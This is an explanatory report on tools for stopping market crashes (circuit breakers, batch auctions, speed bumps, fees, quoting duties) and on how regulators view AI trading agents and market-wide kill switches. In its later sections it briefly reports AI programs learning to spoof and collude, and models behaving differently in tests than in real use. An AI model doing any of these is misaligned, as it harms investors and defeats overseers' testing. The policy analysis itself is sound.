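The United States also has a rule for individual shares, called limit up–limit down. For most large companies, trades can't happen more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, a chaotic morning for US markets, the rule caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, and arbitrageurs can't close the gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings while the fund isn't trading.

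### How a halt can speed up a fall

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with two kinds of investor. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because an optimist can sell as the price falls and repay the loan. Once trading stops, the optimist is stuck with the shares, and more bad news could mean bankruptcy. The fall then speeds up in three steps:

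1. As the price nears the limit, the optimists sell shares to pay off their loans.
2. Only the pessimists can buy these shares, so the price has to fall to what they will pay.
3. The fall brings the limit closer, which gives the remaining borrowers a reason to sell sooner.

Suppose optimists think a share is worth 100 and pessimists think it is worth 90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly an average of the two valuations, weighted by each group's wealth.

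| Optimists' share of wealth | Price without a circuit breaker | Price when the halt begins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 99 | 90 |
| 50% | About 95 | 90 |

The drop is larger when there are few pessimists, because the price normally reflects little of their opinion. The pull of the limit, called the magnet effect, also means that regulators who choose a limit using data from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it.

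An early version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that a circuit breaker made very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less common, but made medium-sized gaps more common and caused prices to move around more during the day. That version reported only losses to investors, because the market it described had no panics for a halt to stop. In the 2024 version, investors as a whole can gain or lose.

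The researchers also studied E-mini S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a limit, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. Volatility rose most steeply near the limit, as the model predicts. But markets tend to become more volatile after large falls even when no halt is near, so this doesn't prove a magnet effect.

### China's four days

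China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a stock market crash the previous year. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both limits, the second just seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both limits again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day, the fourth trading day it was in force.

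China's limits were too tight and too close together. In a market that typically moves by 2.5% a day, a 5% limit is only two ordinary days' movement away, whereas the US limit of 7% is seven days' movement away in a market that moves by 1% a day. And once China's index had fallen 5%, investors knew that a further 2% fall would leave them unable to sell until the next day.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price discovery without stabilising the market. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong once the index was within 3% of the circuit breaker. Two days of data can't show how far prices would have fallen without the rule,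 but the speed of the second fall on each day fits the model well.

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, US shares triggered the 7% limit four times in ten days. These halts didn't lead to a collapse like China's, and the market never fell by 13%. Chen told Vereckey that there had been "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the limit, so the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

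Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. The five-second pause that ended the futures' fall in the Flash Crash was closer to this approach, because it responded to a chain of stop-loss orders in a market with hardly any buyers left. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in its model, halts triggered by volatility instead of the price level had a weaker magnet effect. Traders might still rush to sell if they could see volatility approaching the level that triggers a halt.

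### Frequent batch auctions

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and match them all at a single price. They aimed to end the race to trade against stale quotes and the resulting cost that market makers pass on to investors.

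Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news raises their value to $100.10. A fast firm's buy order reaches the exchange 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 23 microseconds after the news.

| | Continuous trading | Auction every tenth of a second |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 microseconds | The fast firm buys 1,000 shares at $100.01 | The exchange stores the order to buy |
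| After 23 microseconds | The cancellation arrives too late | The exchange cancels the old offer |
| At the next auction | – | The old offer is gone |
| Market maker's loss | $90 | 0 |

A lead of three microseconds would matter only if the auction fell between the two messages, a 3 in 100,000 chance. Even a market maker that failed to cancel would lose less in an auction, because two firms that wanted the same 1,000 shares would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise towards $100.10.

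A faster computer doesn't solve the problem in continuous trading if everyone else has one too. When *N* equally fast firms see the same news, one of them has a stale quote to cancel and the others all try to trade against it. The exchange processes one of the *N* messages first, so the owner of the quote loses with probability

(*N* − 1)/*N*

which is 50% with two firms and 90% with ten.

A delay of at most a tenth of a second would do little harm to price discovery. But Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) found in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* that batch auctions can raise investors' costs when some traders have private information. In their example, a share is worth 1 if one buyer comes and 2 if two do, because each order is a sign that someone knows good news. The two cases are equally likely, and the seller must set its prices before knowing how many buyers will come.

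If the seller offers one share at 1 and another at 2, it breaks even. If it raises the first offer to 1.50, it earns 0.50 when only one buyer comes, and it still breaks even when two come and both pay 2. A rival who offered a share at 1.20 would make 0.20 if one buyer came but lose 0.50 if two came, because the extra offer would lower the auction price to 1.50 for shares worth 2. So nobody undercuts the seller. Eibelshäuser and Smetak conclude that continuous trading is cheaper when trading is busy and often based on private information. To fix the problem with auctions, they suggest letting traders make their offers depend on how many more people want to buy than sell.

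The effect on crashes probably depends on how far apart the auctions are. Jagannathan (2022) took sequences of orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches instead. Batches one second apart gave nearly the same trades and prices, while batches one minute apart made crashes much less severe. The test assumes that traders would have sent the same orders under batching. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that even short batches would make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who didn't fear stale quotes would offer more shares. That could happen, but Jagannathan's test can't show it because it keeps the orders fixed.

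Few exchanges have adopted periodic auctions, which handled about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019. In *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim argue that exchanges may well not gain from the reforms that would be best for society, because they sell fast data and space next to their computers to the firms that race to trade first.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

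Taiwan provides the best natural experiment, although the change there sped trading up. On 23 March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from matching orders in auctions every five seconds to matching them continuously. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones to account for the pandemic, which was disrupting both markets. They left out February to April 2020 and compared the three months before with the three months after.

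| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| Adverse selection | +36.4% |
| Market makers' remaining income per trade | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | +5.1% |
| Volatility | +5.4% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |

As the theory predicts, market makers lost more to faster traders. Their other costs or profits fell, perhaps because they could now adjust their holdings at any moment, and this offset part of the loss, or all of it for the least traded third of the shares. Investors therefore paid more, and prices became more volatile without clearly becoming more accurate. Only one of four measures of efficiency improved.

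Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports nearly the opposite: spreads were lower, prices more stable and price discovery better under continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a large market maker and has an interest in continuous trading. The paper used Hong Kong for comparison, and during a pandemic the choice of comparison can determine the result. Even without a comparison market, the average effective spread in Indriawan and colleagues' sample rose from 22.4 to about 23.5 basis points. A separate study by Riccò and Wang also found that spreads had been lower under the auctions.

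Taiwan's exchange also introduced new types of order that day, including orders to trade at once at whatever price is available, according to the Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). These orders could have affected spreads by themselves.

Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan had already shortened the gap between auctions in stages, from 25 seconds to five. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall on measures of efficiency, liquidity and stability. The best gap may therefore be shorter than 25 seconds but longer than zero. Neither study tested auctions a tenth of a second apart, which would be 50 times as frequent as any Taiwan tried.

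### When rain slowed the fastest traders

Rain provided a different test, because it slowed only the fastest firms. In 2011 and 2012, a few trading firms sent prices from Chicago's futures market to New York by microwave, which was about 30% faster than the fibre-optic cable everyone else used. Heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route interrupted the signal, so these firms had to use the cable too. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compared trading in New York during wet and dry periods.

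Shkilko and Sokolov found that adverse selection and trading costs were lower when the links failed. In the 2016 version of their paper, which covers 100 exchange-traded funds, the price impact of trades fell by about 7% during heavy precipitation, and volatility also fell. This evidence is unusually convincing because trading firms can't control the weather. The results were similar when the researchers counted only rain in Ohio, where few financial firms have offices, which suggests that the effect of rain on traders' moods doesn't explain them.

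Trading volume fell when it rained, probably because traders had fewer stale quotes to trade against. The information still reached New York, about two milliseconds later, but a larger share of it entered prices through market makers' quotes rather than through trades against them.

In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company began selling Chicago prices to anyone who would pay a modest fee. Rain then stopped making a difference, and spreads and volatility fell permanently. The harm seems to have come from a few firms being faster than the rest, since it went away when everyone could be equally fast. The study covers only ordinary trading, so it can't show whether equal speed would help in a crash.

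### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to orders. The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, but updates the price of some standing orders itself without delay. Suppose an investor has asked IEX to keep an order halfway between the best bid and ask in the wider market. When those prices change, a fast firm may try to trade at the old midpoint, but IEX moves the investor's order to the new midpoint while the firm's order is delayed. The delay doesn't protect orders that IEX doesn't update, because their owners' cancellations are delayed just as long.

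An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that trade against existing quotes but not the messages that post or cancel quotes. A one-millisecond delay would give the market maker in the batch-auction example plenty of time to cancel its quote. According to Sánchez Serrano, both these delays and batch auctions would stop the fast traders in Baldauf and Mollner's model from exploiting informed investors' orders. If that works, liquidity could improve, and prices could also become more accurate because research would be more profitable.

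A delay on one exchange among many can let its market makers avoid trading with ordinary investors as well as fast firms. In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds, exempting certain orders that only add liquidity. When an investor sent parts of a large order to several exchanges at once, market makers on Alpha could see the trades elsewhere and cancel their quotes before the investor's order arrived. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that market makers on Alpha lost less, but those on other exchanges faced more adverse selection, and trading costs rose across the market.

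A minimum resting time does the reverse, by forbidding traders to cancel an order until a set period has passed. Sánchez Serrano discusses limits on trading speed as a way to keep slower market makers in business during a crisis. But a rule that stops everyone from cancelling makes stale quotes more expensive for the traders who post them. In the earlier example of a standing offer on a 100-dollar share, a trader who has to leave an order in place for half a second gives away about 0.23 cents a share, compared with 0.01 cents for a millisecond.

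### Fees and taxes

In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began to charge trading firms partly by the number of messages they sent, including cancellations. It needed the money to monitor a large and growing number of orders. A firm that sends 50 messages for every trade pays 50 times as much in message fees per trade as one that sends a single message, so the fee fell mainly on high-frequency market makers.

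Malinova, Park and Riordan found that after the fee on messages took effect, the number of messages fell by about 30% and the bid-ask spread rose by 9%. As one would expect, these effects were the opposite of those of New York's autoquote reform, because the fee gave market makers a reason to update their quotes less often. The fee reduced the load on the regulator's computers, but there is no good evidence that it made crashes less likely.

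A transaction tax charges for trades instead of messages. Supporters hope it will drive out short-term speculators and calm markets. France introduced one in August 2012, at 0.2% of purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion, and had raised it to 0.4% by 2025. A fund that buys €10 million of shares pays €40,000 at that rate. A high-frequency firm that buys and sells the same shares within a day pays nothing, because the tax applies only to shares the buyer still owns at the end of the day. Market making is also exempt.

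Colliard and Hoffmann, in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that trading fell by about 10% under the tax and that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors. They found no evidence that having fewer short-term traders made the market work better, and lower volume made it less liquid. Other researchers found that intraday volatility fell, so the effect on stability is disputed. The tax is also a very blunt way to stop the speed race, because its 0.4% rate is about 80 times the half a basis point that racing is estimated to cost investors in London.

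Italy targeted fast trading more directly with a 2013 law that included a 0.02% charge on orders that traders cancel or change within half a second, once these exceed a set share of their orders. The charge has the same weakness as Canada's fee, because market makers have to change their quotes quickly when news arrives.

Taxes can also change how other rules work. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers, and few stale quotes are mispriced enough for traders to profit from them after paying the tax. Traders may therefore race to trade on stale quotes less in Taiwan than in countries without such a tax, and auctions might save investors more in those countries.

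### Duties to keep quoting

Market-maker obligations are meant to limit the sudden loss of liquidity in a crisis. After the Flash Crash, US regulators banned "stub quotes", the placeholder quotes at which some shares had traded. Market makers in large companies' shares now generally have to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price. The rule prevents trades at one cent, but it doesn't require anyone to offer a good price.

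The European Union's main law on securities markets, MiFID II, goes further by requiring a firm that uses an algorithm for market making to sign an agreement with the exchange and quote for at least half of the trading day. The firm can still stay away for more than four hours of an eight-and-a-half-hour session. The duty also lapses in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to trigger halts in most of the shares the firm quotes. The rule therefore probably does more for liquidity on ordinary and moderately bad days than in a crash. A stricter rule might not help in a crash either, since firms with little capital could go bankrupt or decide not to make markets at all.

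Modest duties on market makers to quote seem to support liquidity. In July 2015, technical failures stopped trading on two US exchanges in the same week while all the others stayed open. One relied on voluntary market makers, and the other, the New York Stock Exchange, had designated market makers with a duty to quote. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi found that liquidity across the market fell only when the designated market makers were absent. Designated market makers receive benefits in return for their duties, so an obligation without such benefits might not have the same effect.

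### Checks on orders before they reach the market

Firm-level controls are meant to stop a faulty program or a typing mistake before it moves prices. The US Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker that gives customers access to an exchange to check their orders first and block any that exceed a credit limit or look like errors in price or size. The rule ended "naked access", in which fast traders used a broker's name to send unchecked orders straight to the exchange.

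These checks take time, so they also slowed some of the fastest firms. Sánchez Serrano cites a study by Chakrabarty and co-authors, which found that trading costs fell after the ban because market makers faced less adverse selection. The ban was designed for safety, but like the rain in the earlier study, it also took away an advantage that only a few firms had.

MiFID II requires similar limits in the EU. It also requires firms to test their algorithms, monitor them in real time and have a kill switch that can cancel all their orders at once. Some now propose kill switches for AI as well.

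A rule only helps if firms follow it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it for breaking the Market Access Rule, because Knight's checks applied to individual orders but didn't stop the firm from building up a far larger position than it could afford.

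Controls at Citigroup partly contained a trader's mistake in London in May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices briefly fell. The damage could have been far worse without the controls and the algorithm's gradual selling.

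### Which tools involve a trade-off

A halt makes prices less accurate only if they would have been accurate without it. It delays price discovery when shares are falling because of bad news, but if they are falling because buyers have disappeared, prices are already wrong and a short pause can help both accuracy and stability. Whether a halt helps or harms price discovery can therefore depend on how regulators design it.

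| Likely result | Tools | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Less accuracy for more stability | Market-wide halts with wide limits; auctions a minute apart | Weak: few halts have occurred, and the auction result assumes that traders don't react |
| Possible gains in both | Checks on orders before they reach the market | Fairly good for trading costs, but mostly from single cases for stability |
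| Possible gains in both | Very short pauses when buyers disappear | One striking case, in 2010 |
| Possible gains in both | Auctions a fraction of a second apart; delays that protect quotes | Good on the cost of unequal speed, but weak on crashes |
| Possible gains in both | Duties to keep quoting | Good on ordinary days, but weak on crashes |
| Probably neither | Market-wide halts with tight limits | Two bad days in China, supported by a model |
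| Probably neither | Message fees, minimum resting times | Good for Canada's fee; mostly theory for resting times |
| Probably neither | Broad transaction taxes | Good on lower liquidity, but disputed on volatility |

The tools that may improve both price discovery and financial stability either make it safer to offer a good price or stop orders that carry no information. Message fees make it more expensive to keep a quote up to date, and minimum resting times delay updates. Both rules hurt the traders that a market most needs when prices start to fall.

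## What financial authorities say about AI in trading

Most financial authorities expect AI to help prices reflect news faster under normal conditions, but they worry that AI traders might all sell at once when markets are under stress. They disagree about whether to write new rules before anyone has seen this happen. So far, most have chosen to monitor the market, run simulations and give firms guidance.

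### How the Bank of England's position changed

Besides the faster price discovery and correlated selling already mentioned, the Bank of England's April 2025 paper, *Financial Stability in Focus*, described the less familiar danger that a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and trade in ways that make them more likely. The paper proposed monitoring but no new limits on trading.

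In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. The journalist Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that Hall described the Bank's job as monitoring, partly to check whether it had missed a risk. If it found a problem, it would usually talk to the firms involved first and then to regulators. This approach could work when firms build up similar positions over months, but it would be too slow for a crash that lasts only minutes.

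The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote on 1 April that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, but that the risk could grow quickly. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI agents might herd and make a sell-off worse. For now, it would keep its rules "technology-agnostic", meaning they apply in the same way whether a person, a formula or a language model makes the decision.

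By the end of June, Breeden was less sure that this would be enough. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference, that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) described this as a change after years of insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

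Arithmetic supports Breeden on human approval, at least for fast trading. Someone who takes 30 seconds to check an order can approve 780 in a 6.5-hour trading day, far too few for a market maker. A pension fund that changes its portfolio once a week could still have a person approve each change. For faster programs, people can set limits in advance but can't approve each trade.

In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This is consistent with what Hall told Parliament a year earlier, because that statement was about the present and the warning was about what might happen.

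The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* followed on 26 November and said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. The summary connects this mainly with cyberattacks and operational failures, not with trading. According to Business Quarter, the committee still thought that important financial functions made little use of AI agents, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. It also recognised that agents could cause harm together even if each did what its owner intended.

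The Bank's assessment of the present danger hardly changed over these 19 months, but the Bank became less confident that its existing rules could deal with a future one, largely because AI was improving faster than it had expected. Breeden admitted in June that the pace had surprised the Bank that spring.

### Simulating a market of AI fund managers

The Bank is running its herding simulations with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare them with simulated managers that follow fixed rules, and study how the models interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. According to the project's poster, the researchers will also look for what causes correlated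 behaviour, test whether it amplifies stress, and try out ways to change it.

Funds that trade by fixed rules can also herd, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. If language models turn out to be less alike than the rules they replace, they could make markets safer.

The project would be most useful for policy if it varied the models and their information separately. Suppose the correlation between agents' trades is 0.6 when they share a model and a news source, 0.5 when only the models differ, and 0.2 when only the news sources differ. A rule about models would then achieve little. The researchers would also need to check which trades were mistakes, since agents that all sell on genuinely bad news are helping price discovery.

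Even a careful simulation may not predict what agents do with real money. Breeden's speech cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. The simulated agents also manage portfolios, so the results will have little bearing on market makers that cancel their quotes within milliseconds. The project was still under way in November 2026, and the partners do not appear to have published any findings.

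### International bodies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was among the first to recommend specific changes. Its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Many of the AI funds traded even more in the turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a possible sign of herding. But the AI funds were small, and heavy trading in a crisis isn't herding unless the funds trade in the same direction. The IMF suggested reviewing circuit breakers and margin rules, and requiring hedge funds and similar firms to disclose more about their use of AI.

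The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has concentrated on monitoring and good practice. Its November 2024 report listed four main concerns: correlated trading, dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and unreliable models and data. The FSB judged that existing rules covered many of these problems and asked authorities to collect better information. It has since drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, in areas such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, chairs the FSB, and the Bank contributed to the practices, so the two institutions' views aren't independent.

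In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a report by its scientific committee. Besides the changes to capital and liquidity rules mentioned earlier, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues suggested in the report adjusting circuit breakers and the rules on market abuse, labeling products that use AI, and requiring AI providers and users to bear some of the losses they cause. The last proposal comes closest to charging firms for the systemic externality, but it would be hard to apply to a sell-off because somebody would have to work out how much of the fall each model caused. The committee advises the Board, so its proposals aren't official EU policy.

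### The United States

Federal Reserve officials have discussed both the benefits and the dangers of AI trading, without proposing a specific limit on it. In *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, Fed governor Cook (2025) said there was early evidence that generative AI could stabilise prices and early evidence that it could destabilise them. Cook cited Hansen and Lee's finding that AI agents herded less than people, as well as evidence that fast programs reacting to the same signal can push prices away from value.

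Cook also presented both sides of the debate about collusion. Learning programs have colluded in theoretical studies, but critics reply that a firm can make a lot of money by refusing to collude when its rivals do, so real firms would try to make their programs different from one another. Cook described a study in which profit-seeking programs discovered spoofing, which is manipulating the market with large orders that are quickly cancelled. Cook was somewhat reassured that trading platforms are using machine learning to detect manipulation.

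Michael Barr, another Fed governor, has sounded more worried. In February 2025 he warned that generative AI could cause herding and amplify volatility, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). That November, he feared that the United States would lower its guardrails too far, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). In 2026 he said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data might react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt the wider market. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he also said few firms yet used generative AI to trade autonomously.

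In a Fed survey published that month, 87% of contacts named AI as an important risk to the financial system. Coglianese (2026) reports in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* that they were worried about cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. The figure therefore isn't evidence of concern about trading programs.

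US market regulators have shown less interest in new rules. In December 2024, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, reminded firms that existing obligations still apply when they use AI, but added no new ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules in 2023 on how brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but withdrew them in June 2025 under new leadership. Those rules dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their customers, so they would have done little to reduce herding.

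The strictest limit in practice may come from an exchange. Cook reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, reminded its members that they must be able to explain and reproduce every decision their algorithms make. This is difficult with a language model because it can give different answers to the same question. Cook thinks such requirements may keep generative AI from placing orders directly on major exchanges.

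| Position | Who holds it | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly monitoring and guidance | FSB; Cook; the Bank of England until mid-2026 | Better data, good practice within firms, simulations |
| Monitoring, with new limits under study | The Bank of England since June 2026 | Possible market-wide kill switches, different goals for agents |
| Clearer guardrails | Barr | Protection against herding, collusion and manipulation, with no specific trading limit |
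| Adjusting existing limits | IMF; the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee | Changes to circuit breakers, with margin rules (IMF) or capital and liquidity rules (the committee) |
| Little need for new AI rules | US market regulators in 2024 and 2025 | Applying existing obligations |

### Checking firms one at a time

Most of the guidance concerns whether each firm understands, tests and controls its own models. A firm can meet every requirement and still hold the same positions as its rivals. Under the Chicago exchange's rule, for example, ten firms could all give the same full and reasonable explanation of why their programs sold.

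Britain's plans for AI suppliers have a similar gap. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would put them under the financial regulators' oversight. By April, the government had designated no company. Breeden's letter says the scheme is meant for suppliers whose failure or disruption could threaten financial stability, but a supplier could run without interruption and still give thousands of clients the same bad advice.

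Breeden replies that supervision should also cover the market as a whole. The Bank has already run exercises in which banks, funds and insurers said how they would respond to a shock, learned how the others had responded, and then answered again. These exercises can expose sales that no single firm's test would reveal. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise $1 billion by selling government bonds to the other nine. Each plan works if only one fund has to sell, but if all ten do, none of them will be buying. AI agents would make the exercises harder because a firm's managers may not know what their agents would do, so the Bank would probably need to test the agents directly.

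Breeden also suggests that the Bank could use AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of how participants affect one another. It would need current positions from hedge funds and trading firms as well as banks. The Bank already relies on meetings with market participants to learn how firms outside its regulation use AI, but these meetings are a poor substitute for data on positions.

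### Changing the models or their goals

Regulators could reduce firms' reliance on shared models by limiting each supplier's market share. This would help if a single supplier's model failed or received false data, but it could satisfy regulators without changing how the agents trade in a crisis. Evidence from Ross and colleagues and from Kohli suggests that models from different companies can behave alike, and that similar risk rules may cause more of the selling than shared models do.

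Breeden's letter and speech also raise the idea of building public policy objectives into AI agents' goals. An agent could, for example, count some of the losses its sales cause other investors as its own. In the earlier example of ten funds, a $100 million sale lowered the price by 0.1% and cost the other nine funds $9 million. An agent that counted a tenth of that loss would add $900,000 to the cost of its sale, or 0.9% of the amount sold.

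An extra cost on selling would discourage hasty sales, but also sales based on good information. If an agent correctly worked out that an asset was overpriced by 0.5%, it would no longer sell, and the price would stay too high. Applying the cost only when markets are under stress could reduce this conflict, but agents would then have a reason to sell just before the stress began.

Firms also have little reason to adopt such a goal voluntarily, because an agent that holds back will lose money to those that don't. Regulators would have to require it and check that agents followed it. Giving every agent the same goal could also make them behave more alike. Breeden presents the idea as a question for the simulations to explore, which seems right at this stage.

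### A market-wide kill switch

European rules already require a firm to be able to cancel all its algorithms' orders at once. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether authorities also need a way to limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". In September 2026, Bailey called for an AI kill switch, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). "Kill switch" can mean a way to turn off an AI system or a way to halt a market, and the two raise different problems.

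A halt to all trading would work much like a circuit breaker, except that the trigger would be a fault in AI models and not a fall in prices. Somebody would have to decide within minutes whether the models were faulty or were reacting correctly to bad news. If a fraction *p* of sharp falls comes from faulty models, and the authorities detect a fraction *d* of these but wrongly blame the models for a fraction *f* of the other falls, then

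share of halts that are justified = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *d* at 90%, the results are:

| Falls caused by faulty models (*p*) | Other falls wrongly blamed on models (*f*) | Halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 2% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% |

In the first row, the authorities are right about 90% of the falls they judge, but two thirds of the halts happen when no model is faulty. Like circuit breakers, those halts would delay price discovery unless buyers had disappeared for another reason.

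The other option is to switch off only the AI agents and let everyone else continue. This removes the agents' buying as well as their selling. In the feedback model described earlier, each 1% fall causes selling that lowers the price by another *k*%. Suppose the agents account for a fraction *a* of that selling and supply a fraction *b* of the market's liquidity, and that halving liquidity doubles the price impact of each sale. Switching them off changes *k* to

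*k* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

The switch therefore helps only if the agents' share of the selling is larger than their share of the liquidity. If *k* was 0.8 beforehand, an initial fall of 2% leads to:

| | *k* | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stay on | 0.8 | 10% |
| Agents off, having done 75% of the selling and supplied 60% of the liquidity | 0.5 | 4% |
| Agents off, having done 50% of the selling and supplied 60% of the liquidity | 1.0 | Keeps falling until new buyers arrive |

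Authorities would have to know both shares during the crisis. In the Treasury rally of 2014, some fast programs drove the price up while others resisted the move, so switching off all of them would have removed both kinds. Exchanges would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. EU rules already require firms to record which algorithm made a decision, but not whether that algorithm uses a language model.

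A kill switch would also leave each agent's positions open. If a fund's agent had bought shares and was about to sell futures as a hedge, the fund would be left with the shares but without the hedge, and its staff might need hours to understand the portfolio. And if traders expected the authorities to use the switch, they might rush to sell first, as they may when a market nears a circuit breaker.

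In her speech, Breeden raises the kill switch only as a question, and only for a market in which faulty AI models have caused a meltdown. Prices in such a market would carry little information, so little would be lost by halting trading briefly. The harder case, which the Bank's committee considers possible, is when the models work as intended but all try to sell. A kill switch designed for faulty models would not apply in that case.

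A national kill switch would also have limited reach, because an agent that can't sell shares in London may sell similar ones in New York. Breeden wants central banks and regulators to build cooperation on AI before a crisis. For a kill switch, this would mean agreeing on who can use it, what evidence they need, and whether other countries must stop trading too.
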